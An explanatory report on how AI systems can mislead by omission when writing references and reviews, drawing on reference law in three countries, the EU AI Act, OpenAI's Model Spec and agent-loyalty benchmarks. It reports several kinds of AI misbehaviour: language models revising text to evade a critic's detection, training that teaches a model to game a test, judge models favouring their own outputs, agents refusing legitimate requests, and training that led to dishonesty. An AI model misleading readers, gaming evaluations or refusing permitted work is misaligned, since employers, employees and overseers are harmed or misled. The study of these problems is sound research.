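The closest existing test of misleading without lying involves legislation. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2025), one language model acted as a lobbyist and another as a critic. The lobbyist proposed an amendment that would benefit a particular company, but had to hide which one. The critic then compared the companies that might benefit and picked the most likely one.

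An earlier version of the study, *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (2024), used 936 real bills from the US Congress, each matched with 4 to 12 companies, for a total of 4,439 bill-company pairs. A critic guessing at random would have been right about 21% of the time.

Critics identified the right company in 43–84% of first drafts, depending on the model. Each critic explained how it had found the company, and the lobbyist used the explanation to revise its text. In one illustration, an amendment funding research on "cardiovascular diseases" pointed too clearly to a heart-treatment company, so the lobbyist replaced the phrase with "regenerative medicines", which still covered the company's work.

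After up to two revisions, detection fell by 14–42 percentage points. For the largest model, Qwen 72B, it fell from 84% to about 41%. Part of the drop may have come from the extra attempts, since a lobbyist only had to fool the critic once. The revised amendments still delivered most of the planned benefits, with Qwen's rate falling only from 96% to 84%. Ten human evaluators checked a sample and largely agreed with the automated scoring of benefits. They also considered 83% of the planned benefits substantial.

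Dogra and colleagues told the lobbyist to conceal the company, so the experiment shows what models can do on request, not how they usually behave. When they removed that instruction in a smaller test with another model, detection rose from 62% to 78%. The experiment also used models as critics, and it tested amendments, which are proposals rather than descriptions. Still, few benchmarks test for this kind of distortion, and the design would be easy to adapt.

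For a portrait, the tester could show readers Lind's four facts and five lists of faults, only one of them hers, and ask which list is hers. If readers pick the right one about 20% of the time, they are doing no better than chance. They might do worse if the portrait makes a safety warning seem especially unlikely.

The revisions also show that a model can use a critic's explanations to write text that the critic will accept. If a developer trained a reference writer against a coverage test, it might learn to mention every fault in the vaguest wording that still earned credit. Abdulhai and colleagues used belief misalignment in training, and for the house seller it fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a similar model with ordinary training. The task score was also lower (0.40 against 0.53). To find out whether such training works or only teaches a model to score well on the test, the tester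 needs human readers who played no part in the training.

### Bad records and recognisable tests

All three tests measure faithfulness to the file, so they cannot correct for a file that is inaccurate, incomplete or biased. If a faulty alarm had gone off all week and Lind restarted the boiler on her manager's orders, but the file recorded only the warning, a portrait could score perfectly and still treat her unfairly. A manager who disliked her might also have recorded every mistake she made and none of her colleagues'.

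An expert's summary is also not a safe substitute for the record. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. All 98 had at least one important discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 7.1 and 10.7 per note. If a manager's own reference for Lind served as the model answer, an AI system that left out the boiler would lose no marks for the omission if the manager had left it out too. A tester who has the underlying emails, reports and interviews should build the list of facts from those.

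Models may also behave better if they recognise a test. Blandfort and Pawar note that their methods could not detect this, so some models might have behaved well because they were being tested. A tidy list of 20 facts with a skipped safety check in the middle looks suspicious, and three requests that differ only in whose file it is would look more suspicious if the model could see them all. Testers can hide the facts in ordinary emails and reports, vary the names and details, and run each request separately. They could then compare the results with portraits that real users had agreed to share.

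### Can a model judge score a portrait fairly?

A large test would probably need model judges, and the name on a text can change the scores they give. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no stories, so a judge could not recognise a model by its prose.

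When the judges did not know who had made each selection, most scored their own higher on average. This preference largely disappeared after the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score and adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges. But all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own selection" than to those labelled "another language model", by about 0.4 points on average, while the true source made almost no difference.

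A label can also lower a text's rating. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics under different labels. Three of the four agreed less with a statement when told they had written it. All four agreed less when told the writer was a person from China. A developer therefore can't correct for labels by subtracting a fixed amount, and should remove them wherever possible. A portrait's subject may be harder to hide, and a judge that reacts to a writer's nationality may also react to Lind's.

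Judges may also favour their own writing when it is unlabelled. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback that OpenAI's model o1 and nine teaching assistants gave on 90 answers by programming students. Human experts rated the model's feedback higher than the assistants' on average, but a language model acting as judge rated its own feedback higher than the experts did. A judge can therefore be right that its text is better and still exaggerate the difference. Chae and colleagues found little preference of this kind, perhaps because their judges assessed choices rather than prose. Xu and colleagues' CV-screening models, which read prose, strongly preferred their own summaries.

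It is probably safest to ask a model judge narrow questions, such as "Does this portrait mention a formal warning for restarting a boiler without a safety check?" A bias toward polished prose is less likely to affect a yes-or-no answer than a fairness rating. People also find it hard to judge whether a text is misleading. Liang and colleagues found that their human labellers could barely agree on what counted as paltering. Even for narrow questions, the tester should hide the writer's identity, use judges from more than one company and have people check a sample.

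### What a credible benchmark would need

A credible benchmark would begin with several hundred files on employees in different occupations, each stating who will read the description and what they must decide. The files should include both excellent and poor employees, because if every file were as favourable as Lind's, a system that made everyone sound slightly above average might look accurate. People who hire for these jobs would set the weights. Each file would have three versions, with the employee identified as the user, a stranger or a rival.

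The benchmark's designers would also have to show that it can recognise a fair portrait. They could write a balanced portrait for each file, make a copy that omits one important fact, and check that the test flags only the copy. Removing a fact cleanly can be hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 44% of their attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Some copies should omit a favourable fact, so that a system could not earn a good score by being harsh.

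For comparison, managers and referees should write portraits from the same files under the same length limit. The test also needs enough portraits to distinguish a habit from chance. If two systems each wrote 100 portraits, and one mentioned the boiler in 20% of them and the other in 40%, the difference would be about three times the standard error. But 100 portraits of one engineer would show little about how a system describes nurses, so the designers should mostly add files rather than repeat requests for the same ones.

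The benchmark should test finished products as well as the models they use, since a product also determines which records its model receives. Some files should stay secret, or developers could train on them. The results should report selection, favouritism towards the user and readers' errors separately, because in a single average, a good score for treating strangers and rivals as well as the user could offset a bad score for omitting the boiler.

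## What does the law require of references and evaluations?

In the United States, Britain and Germany, an employer can break the law by giving a reference even if every statement of fact in it is true. American courts have mainly protected the people who rely on references, while British courts, in the leading cases, have protected the person described. German law requires a reference to be both truthful and kind, and employers have responded by writing in a code that many readers don't know. The leading cases in all three countries concern references written by humans.

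### Half-truths in American law

A 13-year-old student, known in court as Randi W., alleged that her vice-principal, Robert Gadams, had sexually assaulted her. School districts that had employed Gadams earlier had written him glowing references even though, according to her complaint, they knew of accusations of sexual misconduct against him. None of the letters mentioned the accusations. One official praised his "genuine concern" for students and "outstanding rapport" with them, and wrote that he "wouldn't hesitate to recommend Mr. Gadams for any position!" Another district recommended Gadams "without reservation" after allegedly forcing him to resign.

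In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether Randi W. could sue the school districts that had recommended Gadams, assuming her allegations were true. The districts argued that no reasonable person expects a letter of recommendation to tell the whole truth, so a letter that mentions only good qualities cannot mislead anyone about the bad ones. The court disagreed. Because the districts had chosen to describe Gadams's character, they also had to disclose any facts that "materially qualify" the description. The court reasoned that their letters were "misleading half-truths" because the unreserved praise strongly implied that he was safe to work with female students.

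The court held that the writer of a reference owes a duty to outsiders like Randi W. only if misrepresenting the facts would create a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury. The districts could have avoided liability by sending a "no comment" letter that confirmed only basic details such as dates of employment, because a former employer generally has no duty to volunteer bad news.

The Fifth Circuit's *Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates* (2008), a federal appeal decided under Louisiana law, shows that liability for a reference can depend on the difference between silence and a half-truth. Robert Berry was an anaesthetist at Lakeview Medical, a Louisiana hospital. In March 2001 his partners in an anaesthesia practice fired him after staff found him groggy and unfit to work while on duty. Their termination letter said he had put patients at "significant risk".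 Sixty-eight days after signing it, two of the partners wrote him references. One called him an excellent clinician who would be an asset to any anaesthesia service, and the other recommended him highly. Neither mentioned his drug use or his dismissal.

Kadlec, a hospital in Washington State, relied on these letters and took him on. In November 2002 one of his patients stopped breathing after a routine operation and never regained consciousness. Kadlec's insurer spent about $8.2 million on legal costs and settling her family's lawsuit. The hospital and insurer then sued the partners' practice and Lakeview Medical.

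Lakeview Medical had been more careful than the partners. Kadlec had sent it a questionnaire with direct questions about disciplinary action and signs of impairment. The hospital was answering requests about 14 doctors at the time and completed the forms for 13. For Berry, it sent a short letter that gave only the dates he had been on its staff, and it said the letter was short because of the large number of inquiries.

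A jury found against both the partners and the hospital. The Fifth Circuit upheld the partners' liability because their praise had created a false impression, which they then had a duty to correct. But it reversed the judgment against Lakeview Medical, whose letter had neither praised Berry nor recommended him. The judges thought the hospital might have had an ethical obligation to disclose what it knew, but they found no legal one. They worried that a legal duty to disclose would expose employers to defamation claims, invade employees' privacy and force employers to work out which facts they had to reveal.

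The hospital's letter was evasive, but it gave Kadlec a reason to be suspicious. A recruiter who asks detailed questions and gets only two dates in reply can see that something is missing, just as the philosophy department could when it read Grice's letter about the pupil's English. The partners' letters of praise gave no such sign. This is a good reason to treat praise more strictly than silence, although a busy recruiter could still believe the hospital's excuse.

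Neither case settles how a court would treat the portrait of Mara Lind. The letters in both cases contained sweeping opinions as well as omissions, and the Fifth Circuit called the partners' letters "false on their face". Lind's portrait gives four facts and no recommendation. If she later skipped another check and a boiler explosion injured someone, the victim's lawyer could argue that the portrait implied she was safe to run boilers, and her old employer would reply that it did not. Adding "I recommend her without reservation" would make the victim's case much stronger, and a chatbot asked for a warm letter could easily add it.

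The rule may also discourage employers from writing references. Education Week (1997) reported after the Randi W. ruling that more school districts and other employers were declining to give references or were sending "no comment" letters about problem employees. A 1994 California amendment shields employers from defamation claims over references that they base on credible evidence and give without malice, but saying nothing is still less risky than giving a balanced account.

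### The British duty to be fair

British law on references developed from a case about one that was too harsh. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), an insurance salesman lost his job and applied to another company, but his former employer's reference described him as dishonest. The trial judge found that he had been incompetent but honest, and that the employer had investigated carelessly. A libel claim would have failed because English law protects a reference if its writer honestly believes it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by four votes to one that an employer must take reasonable care when preparing a reference and can owe the employee compensation if it does not.

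*Bartholomew v Hackney* (1998) is closer to the problem of selection. Hackney council had suspended an employee over alleged financial irregularities, and he left under a settlement before the disciplinary case ended. In its reference, the council mentioned the suspension and explained that the proceedings had lapsed when he left. A prospective employer then withdrew its offer. He argued that the reference was unfair, although every statement in it was correct.

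The Court of Appeal agreed that a reference must not be unfair or misleading overall, even if each part is accurate, but it does not have to be comprehensive. The employee lost because the reference was fair as a whole and leaving out the suspension could have misled the new employer. In *Cox v Sun Alliance Life* (2001), the same court added that employers should make an unfavourable statement only if they have investigated the matter and have reasonable grounds for believing the statement.

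By this standard, a reference that described Lind's calculation error at length and ignored her achievements could be unlawful even if every word were true. The flattering portrait does not harm her, so a power plant that relied on it would have to bring its own claim for negligent misstatement. It would need to show that her old employer had taken responsibility for the information and that relying on it was reasonable. British employers can usually avoid both risks by confirming only dates and job titles, since most have no duty to give a reference at all.

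### Truth and benevolence in Germany

In Germany, section 109 of the Trade Regulation Code gives every employee who leaves a job the right to a written reference. The reference must at least describe the type of work and how long it lasted, and the employee can demand that it also cover performance and conduct. According to *Arbeitszeugnisse ausstellen und beurteilen* (2025), a guide from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, courts have upheld this right even for someone who worked for only two days.

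The section also requires clear and understandable language. It forbids any feature or phrase whose purpose is to say something about the employee other than what is apparent from the reference's form or wording. Grice's letter about the philosophy pupil would probably break this rule, since it is meant to convey a message that does not appear in the text.

The Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, also requires a reference to be true and benevolent. Benevolent means that it should not make the employee's career harder without good reason. Truth comes first if the two conflict, so an employer must not hide anything essential, but it should phrase criticism considerately and normally leave out isolated incidents that are not typical of the employee.

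That last point matters for Lind. Five late inspection reports in twelve months are a pattern, but she skipped the boiler check only once. Her employer might reasonably leave the warning about the boiler check out of the reference, or decide that it is too serious to omit for an engineer who works with boilers. Even if the employer leaves the warning out, the reference should not praise her attention to safety.

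An employer who writes an overly favorable reference can be liable to the next employer. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice, which hears civil cases, ruled against an employer that had praised an employee's reliability in a reference. The employer later discovered that the employee had embezzled money, but did not warn the company that had hired him because of the reference. The vbw guide therefore advises employers not to write courtesy references.

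Employers also can't lower their assessment out of irritation. According to the guide, a final reference may be worse than an earlier interim one only if the employee's performance or conduct has seriously changed, and the employer has to prove the change. A Zurich labour court applied a similar Swiss rule to an executive assistant (Arbeitsgericht Zürich, 2026). Her interim reference credited her with "very good results". After she sent colleagues a sarcastic farewell email, her final reference described results "of good quality and quantity". The court restored the original wording because the email had nothing to do with the quality of her work over several years.

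### How "to our satisfaction" became a poor mark

German employers have to write references that are both truthful and kind, so they cannot easily say that someone's work was barely adequate. Instead, they use a scale of compliments that corresponds to German school marks.

| Phrase in the reference | Literal meaning | Usual mark |
|---|---|---|
| *stets zu unserer vollsten Zufriedenheit* | always to our fullest satisfaction | 1 (very good) |
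| *stets zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit* | always to our full satisfaction | 2 (good) |
| *zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit* | to our full satisfaction | 3 (satisfactory) |
| *zu unserer Zufriedenheit* | to our satisfaction | 4 (adequate) |
| *im Großen und Ganzen zu unserer Zufriedenheit* | by and large to our satisfaction | 5 (poor) |
| *hat sich bemüht* | made an effort | 6 (fail) |

A trained reader can use the scale to recover information that politeness would otherwise remove. A recruiter who knows it can tell that "to our satisfaction" ranks below three other compliments, much as Milgrom's sceptical buyer draws conclusions from what a salesman leaves out. The scale can also help employees. An employer can describe a weak performer truthfully without humiliating them in a document they may have to show for years, and an employee who knows the scale can challenge a bad mark in court.

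The same phrase misleads everyone else. Suppose Lind's manager writes in her reference that she worked "to our satisfaction". A large German company might reject her, while a small business or a foreign employer might think her manager was pleased. She might think so too, and send the reference to dozens of companies before anyone explains it. The scale seems hard to reconcile with the ban on hidden meanings, but courts accept it because they consider it established usage and the phrases do express different degrees of satisfaction.

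The code also conveys few specific facts. From a mark of 3, the power plant might learn that Lind was an average engineer, but not that she restarted a boiler without the safety check. The marks have become inflated too. In 2014 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of a dental practice employee who had received a 3 and wanted a 2. Lower courts had sided with her, partly because studies suggested that nearly 90% of references contained a 1 or a 2. The Federal Labour Court held that 3 was still the middle of the scale, so an employee who wants a better mark must prove that she earned it. It pointed out that some references in those studies might have been untruthful favours.

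As with inflated school grades, nearly everyone can get a 2, so even a trained reader learns little from it except that the employer did not consider the employee one of the weakest.

Readers can also infer messages that the employer did not intend. In a 2011 case, an employer had written that it had "come to know" a man as very interested and highly motivated. He argued that in the code "come to know" meant the opposite. The Federal Labour Court rejected this because an objective reader would not understand the phrase that way. In 2008, however, the court ruled on a newspaper editor whose reference did not mention his ability to work under pressure. It explained that if references in an occupation customarily mention a quality, leaving it out can be a hidden hint that the employee lacks it, and the employee can demand that the employer add it.

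Employers usually cannot solve this by printing the marks openly, because the Federal Labour Court held in 2021 that a table of marks, like a school report, does not normally satisfy the employee's right to a full reference. In the court's view, only continuous prose can show what distinguishes one employee from another. This assumes that the writer has thought about the individual.

### When AI writes or reads the code

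In Bitkom's survey, 14% of German companies already use AI to write references, so there is a real possibility that some references will give a mark the manager didn't intend. A manager could tell a chatbot that he was satisfied with Lind and get back the German for "to our satisfaction", which would give her a 4. If he asked for something warmer, he might get "always to our fullest satisfaction" and give her a 1 without realising it. A system could also leave out a quality that engineers' references usually mention, and a recruiter might read the omission as deliberate. These are inferences from how the code works, because no study of AI-written references seems to have tested whether models use it correctly.

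A tool designed for German references could make the code more reliable. It could ask the manager for a mark, show him the matching phrase and warn him if the rest of the text suggested a different mark, but it would not tell him whether the employee deserved it.

AI may do more to help people read references. An employee can paste one into a chatbot and ask what it means, which used to require a lawyer or an experienced colleague. That makes the code less secret and fairer to people who never learned it. But a model trained on internet lists of supposed secret phrases might mistake an innocent sentence for an insult, as the man in the 2011 case did. A recruiter's system could misread the references of hundreds of applicants in the same way, and they might never learn why they weren't invited to an interview.

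If AI systems both write and read references, the prose becomes a roundabout way of sending a number. The manager chooses a rating of 2, one system turns it into a page of compliments, and another turns the page back into a 2. A specific fact about Lind reaches the recipient only if both systems keep it.

### Which evaluations the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, including many in employment. The high-risk uses include systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including those that evaluate candidates. They also include systems intended for decisions about promotion, dismissal or terms of work, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring or evaluating performance and behaviour at work. These systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements such as those on risk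 management, data quality and human oversight.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these categories broadly. Performance evaluation includes appraisals "generated by AI systems that feed directly into employee files", so a product that writes Lind's annual review is probably high-risk. Candidate evaluation includes qualitative judgements as well as scores, and the system only has to appreciably influence the final decision, not make it.

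A manager's signature does not change a system's category. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, preparatory work or improving something a person has already finished. A tool that corrects the grammar of a review Lind's manager wrote could be exempt. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they process personal data automatically to assess things like performance or reliability.

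Job references are harder to classify. They influence recruitment, but the old employer, rather than the new one, uses the system that writes them. The draft also suggests that tools which "merely present factual information" about candidates, such as an unaltered employment history, may fall outside the rules. The four-fact portrait contains only facts, but choosing those four is a judgement about Lind. The word "unaltered" suggests that a selective summary should not qualify, though a company selling one might argue otherwise.

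The Act also leaves out much everyday use, because whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because one manager pastes in his notes. A company that turns such a chatbot into a tool for evaluating staff can take on the provider's duties, but the line between the two cases is unclear. Systems that give performance feedback only to the worker are generally not high-risk, so the chatbot that describes Lind to herself is probably not covered.

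As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk employment systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. The guidelines could still change. In June, Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) reported that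 the Commission expected to finish them by the end of 2026.

Some other parts of the Act already apply, but they are unlikely to help a reader of Lind's reference. The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, with narrow exceptions, took effect in February 2025. Transparency duties, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, followed in August 2026. The Act's duty to disclose AI-written text is aimed at text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, and a private reference is not published.

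### Who is responsible for a signed AI draft?

An employer almost certainly remains responsible for a reference that an AI system drafted. Under *Randi W.*, the writer of the letter has the duty not to mislead, and a manager who signs and sends a draft adopts it as his own. British law requires the employer to take reasonable care in preparing a reference, whatever tools it uses. In Germany, the employer owes the employee the reference, and according to the vbw guide, the person who signs it must be recognisably senior to the employee and have authority to give them instructions.

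Using AI could make it harder to prove that the signer meant to mislead. In *Kadlec*, the two partners had signed Berry's termination letter only weeks before praising him. A manager who skims a draft without noticing that the boiler warning is missing may not have meant to mislead anyone. But a negligence claim does not require intent, and the rule the California court adopted covers a failure to take reasonable care in checking or communicating information. If the warning was in Lind's file, the injured person could argue that a careful manager would have looked there before recommending her for a boiler room. The manager's employer might then try to recover its losses from the software company, depending on their contract.

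It is unclear whether any court has ruled on an AI-drafted reference or performance review that a person signed. Courts have dealt with other signed AI drafts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using AI but held the lawyers responsible for accuracy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

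Both cases involved false statements, which a careful person could have found by checking the text. Under the American half-truth rule and the British requirement of overall fairness, Lind's manager also has to ask whether the facts left out of the four-fact portrait would change the impression it gives, which he cannot judge from the draft alone.

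## What should an AI do when asked for the best possible portrait?

When Mara Lind's manager asks a chatbot for "the best possible reference", he could mean the most persuasive one or the one most useful to the employer. To write the most persuasive reference, the chatbot has to act as an advocate and pick facts that favour Lind, such as her licence. To write the most useful one, it has to act as an evaluator and include whatever matters for the job, which means mentioning the boiler as well as the licence.

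Neither role is dishonest in itself. A defence lawyer presents one side of a case, but the judge knows this and hears the other side. Readers are misled when they mistake an advocate's text for an evaluation. An AI system can't prevent this by always playing the same role. If it always wrote as an evaluator, Lind's CV would list her late inspection reports, and she would lose interviews to engineers with worse records. Employers, though, would have little reason to read references from a system that always wrote as an advocate.

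### When may the writer take sides?

Employers know that candidates argue for themselves in a CV, so an AI system can choose Lind's best facts, put the most relevant ones first and leave out the boiler. It should still avoid selections that readers wouldn't expect even in a CV. An employer knows that Lind will omit her failures, but he may not suspect that she has the "shortest average repair time in her team" because the team is slow. Writing "in her team of four" would at least show him that she is being compared with only three others.

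Employers ask for references because they don't want to rely on the candidate's own account, so a referee who selects facts as freely as the candidate would isn't much use to them. The manager can still be warm, and he can leave out the two overspent projects if they are irrelevant to the job. But he shouldn't recommend Lind for a boiler room without mentioning the warning, and if an AI system gives him a draft that leaves it out, it should point out the omission.

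In a performance review, a manager judges an employee on behalf of the firm. The firm needs the review to decide on pay and promotion, and the employee needs it to find out what to improve, so the writer of a review has the least room for advocacy.

Some documents mix these roles. Many firms ask employees to assess themselves and use the answers to help set their pay. Lind would be writing about herself, as in a CV, but her manager may rely on her answers when he writes his review. What an AI system should write for her depends largely on the question. If it is about her achievements, the system can give her best ones. If it is about what went badly, "I sometimes take on too much" would be evasive from someone with a formal warning. She needn't volunteer every fault, because her manager has the file and can check it. But if he asks an AI system to turn her answers into his review, that system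 should check the file, since nobody else may do so.

Busy referees also ask candidates to draft their own references, which the referees then sign. The AI system is then serving Lind, but the employer will think her manager chose the facts, so the draft should meet the standard for a reference. The system could write the praise she wants and add a separate note for her manager, listing the claims he needs to confirm and any important facts he should consider adding. Lind could delete the note before sending him the draft, but he already knows about the warning and is responsible for what he signs.

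In both cases, who typed the request matters less than whose judgement the reader thinks he is getting and what he asked.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That would presumably cover a request to explain why Lind is the firm's safest engineer.

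The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest and mostly forbid actions such as causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. Rules that only OpenAI can adjust come next, followed by instructions from developers and users. Guidelines on matters such as style rank lowest.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users can change a model's default tone by implying a preference, but they can override its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction. Avoiding sycophancy is also a default.

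These rules suggest that a model writing Lind's reference should treat similar-sounding requests differently. If her manager asks for a warm letter, the model can write warmly. If he asks for the best possible letter, it should stay objective, because he hasn't explicitly told it to hide anything. If he tells it to leave out the warning, the default no longer applies, and the model could reasonably comply if the job is designing pumps. The fixed rules might still forbid the omission for a job in a boiler room, since a half-true reference that puts people at risk of injury can be unlawful.

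OpenAI doesn't want its models to moralise either. In one of its examples, a user asks for help with a tobacco company's business plan, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't lecture Lind's manager on honesty, but it could tell him in one sentence that the draft omits a safety warning.

The Model Spec also says that personalisation in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override anything ranked above a guideline. So if a chatbot has learned that Lind dislikes criticism, it could phrase its criticism more gently, but it shouldn't describe her less objectively.

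The ranking determines whose instructions the model should follow. The employer gives none, so the ranking doesn't settle what the model owes to readers who are not its users. OpenAI's goals include preventing serious harm to "users or others", which might cover a boiler explosion. But an inflated reference usually does less serious harm, such as leading a firm to hire the weaker of two engineers.

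Other AI companies share OpenAI's focus on the user. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), AI companies have largely adopted a definition of honesty that includes giving accurate information without misleading the user. A model could tell Lind's manager exactly what it had left out, help him mislead the power plant, and still meet that definition.

A model may have no information about the power plant at all. OpenAI notes that when other companies build its models into their software, a model cannot detect whether there is a separate user or what that user sees. The maker of a reference tool should therefore tell the model what kind of document it is writing, for which job and for whom.

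### Do models follow the published rules?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model wrote 2,360 prompts covering 118 rules, and models judged the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's rules, which were written for an earlier chatbot, 64% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules, 74% and 79%. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke OpenAI's rule to be "rationally optimistic" by giving unrealistic guarantees to a student who had failed an exam.

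The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure how often the models broke the rules in everyday use. Some judges were also stricter than others, some of the rules were ambiguous, and all the models are now old.

OpenAI has since published a test suite meant to measure how well models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). It reports broad improvement over time, a small part of which it attributes to judging older models by newer rules. It also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. Training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, as happened with the GPT-4o update, and it can't cover every situation. A high overall score would be weak evidence about how a model writes portraits, since it could follow most of the rules and still choose facts to flatter people.

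### Agents that keep secrets for someone

Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI agents are loyal to the person they represent. Most of this work concerns bargaining and similar dealings rather than portraits, but the agent's position is much the same, since it has information about the person it serves that a third party would want.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 75 tasks. In one, the agent sells a used car for someone who would accept $12,000, and a model playing the buyer tries to learn that figure. The agent fails if it reveals the figure or gives in to pressure. It also fails if it refuses a reasonable request from the seller, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

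On a core set of 36 tasks, nine of the 13 models failed at most about 20% of the time. Three others failed 54–75% of the time, mostly because they refused reasonable requests. Li and Shi then wrote instructions telling models to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger. In nine of 12 separate tests, those instructions led a model to refuse legitimate requests from the person it represented, such as a request to draft her self-review. Labelling each message to show whom the model was talking to reduced the number of refusals to three. Honesty rules could cause the same problem. A system told never to omit a fault might refuse to write an ordinary CV, and telling it who will read the document might help.

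Training an agent to negotiate hard may make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed this training for the next version, which was more honest but worse at negotiating and easier to scam.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained three small models to protect information. Their dataset has 10,298 examples, covering situations such as price negotiations, disputes and applications. In training, a second model read each of the agent's replies and tried to work out the private facts about the person served. The agent's score was:

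reward = task success − 0.5 × leakage

The leakage score gives more weight to more serious secrets. After training, leakage fell from 37% to 6% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 57% to 13% for Marin 8B and from 58% to 19% for Qwen3 4B. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which did not receive this training, scored 11% and 19%. The three trained models also did better at their tasks.

This reward would be dangerous to use for training a reference writer. Suppose a developer marked Lind's warning as a high-severity secret, with a weight of 3, and her late reports as a medium-severity one, with a weight of 2. A reference that mentioned only the warning would have a leakage of 3/5, or 0.6, and would lose 0.3 points. With a task score of 1, it would earn 0.7, while a reference with the same task score that mentioned neither secret would earn 1.0.

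Huang and colleagues took steps to avoid rewarding improper concealment. They left out cases where the law or an institution requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals in an immigration application. They also rewrote the 0.4% of information-protection scenarios that put the user in an indefensible position, such as wanting help to conceal deliberate wrongdoing. They instructed the agent to be truthful, but truthfulness was not part of this reward. They had a judge look for false or misleading statements in 500 replies from each model, then reviewed the replies it flagged. They found such statements in at most 3.1% of replies, with similar rates before and after training. This is reassuring about false statements, but a judge looking for misleading statements could easily miss misleading omissions.

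Loyalty and honesty need separate scores, and a third benchmark partly provides them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models (ones anybody can download) on 1,435 negotiations from a set of 1,764. To succeed, an agent had to get the right outcome without accepting worse terms than its instructions allowed, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential facts. Success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. At least one of these breaches occurred in 48% of the agreements the models reached, so reaching an agreement was poor evidence of having served someone well.

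Liu scores candour separately, but only the agent's candour towards the person it serves. An agent loses marks if it asks that person to approve an amount the other side hasn't offered, which happened in 0–27% of negotiations, depending on the model. The study also describes a way to detect false claims to the other side, but its published figures don't include such claims. For a reference, candour towards the other side matters most, because the employer is the one who might be misled.

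### What loyalty means in agency law

The law of agency deals with people who act on someone else's behalf. An agent owes the person they serve a duty of loyalty, which means putting that person's interests ahead of their own. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent with $10,000 to spend on goods finds them for $9,000. The agent may not charge $10,000 and keep the difference.

Riedl and Desai warn that an AI agent could be loyal to the company behind it instead of the user. A shopping agent might pick an item for $450 over the same item for $425 because the company has a deal with the seller. Flattery can be disloyal in the same way. If a chatbot hides Lind's recurring problem with deadlines because happy users keep their subscriptions, it puts the developer's interests above hers. OpenAI has promised to optimise its models' answers to benefit users, rather than to raise revenue or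 keep users on the site when that doesn't benefit them.

A loyal agent also stays within its authority, even when going further would help the person it serves. It has explicit authority from its instructions and implied authority to do what it reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. A manager who asks for the best possible reference has implicitly authorised the system to choose the wording and arrange the facts. He probably hasn't authorised it to hide a safety warning, which could expose him and his firm to a lawsuit. A loyal assistant would tell him about the omission for his own sake. Riedl and Desai also point out that no instruction from the person served overrides the law.

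Under agency law, an outsider who deals with an agent should also be able to find out whom the agent represents. Riedl and Desai think AI agents in online commerce need a similar rule, though they caution against treating software like a human agent, partly because courts can't punish software as they can a person. The comparison is still useful for portraits because it separates duties that AI companies often lump together. A system can serve Lind faithfully while telling the employer that it represents Lind.

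### Comparing possible rules

Each of these rules would change what a power plant learns from Lind's reference.

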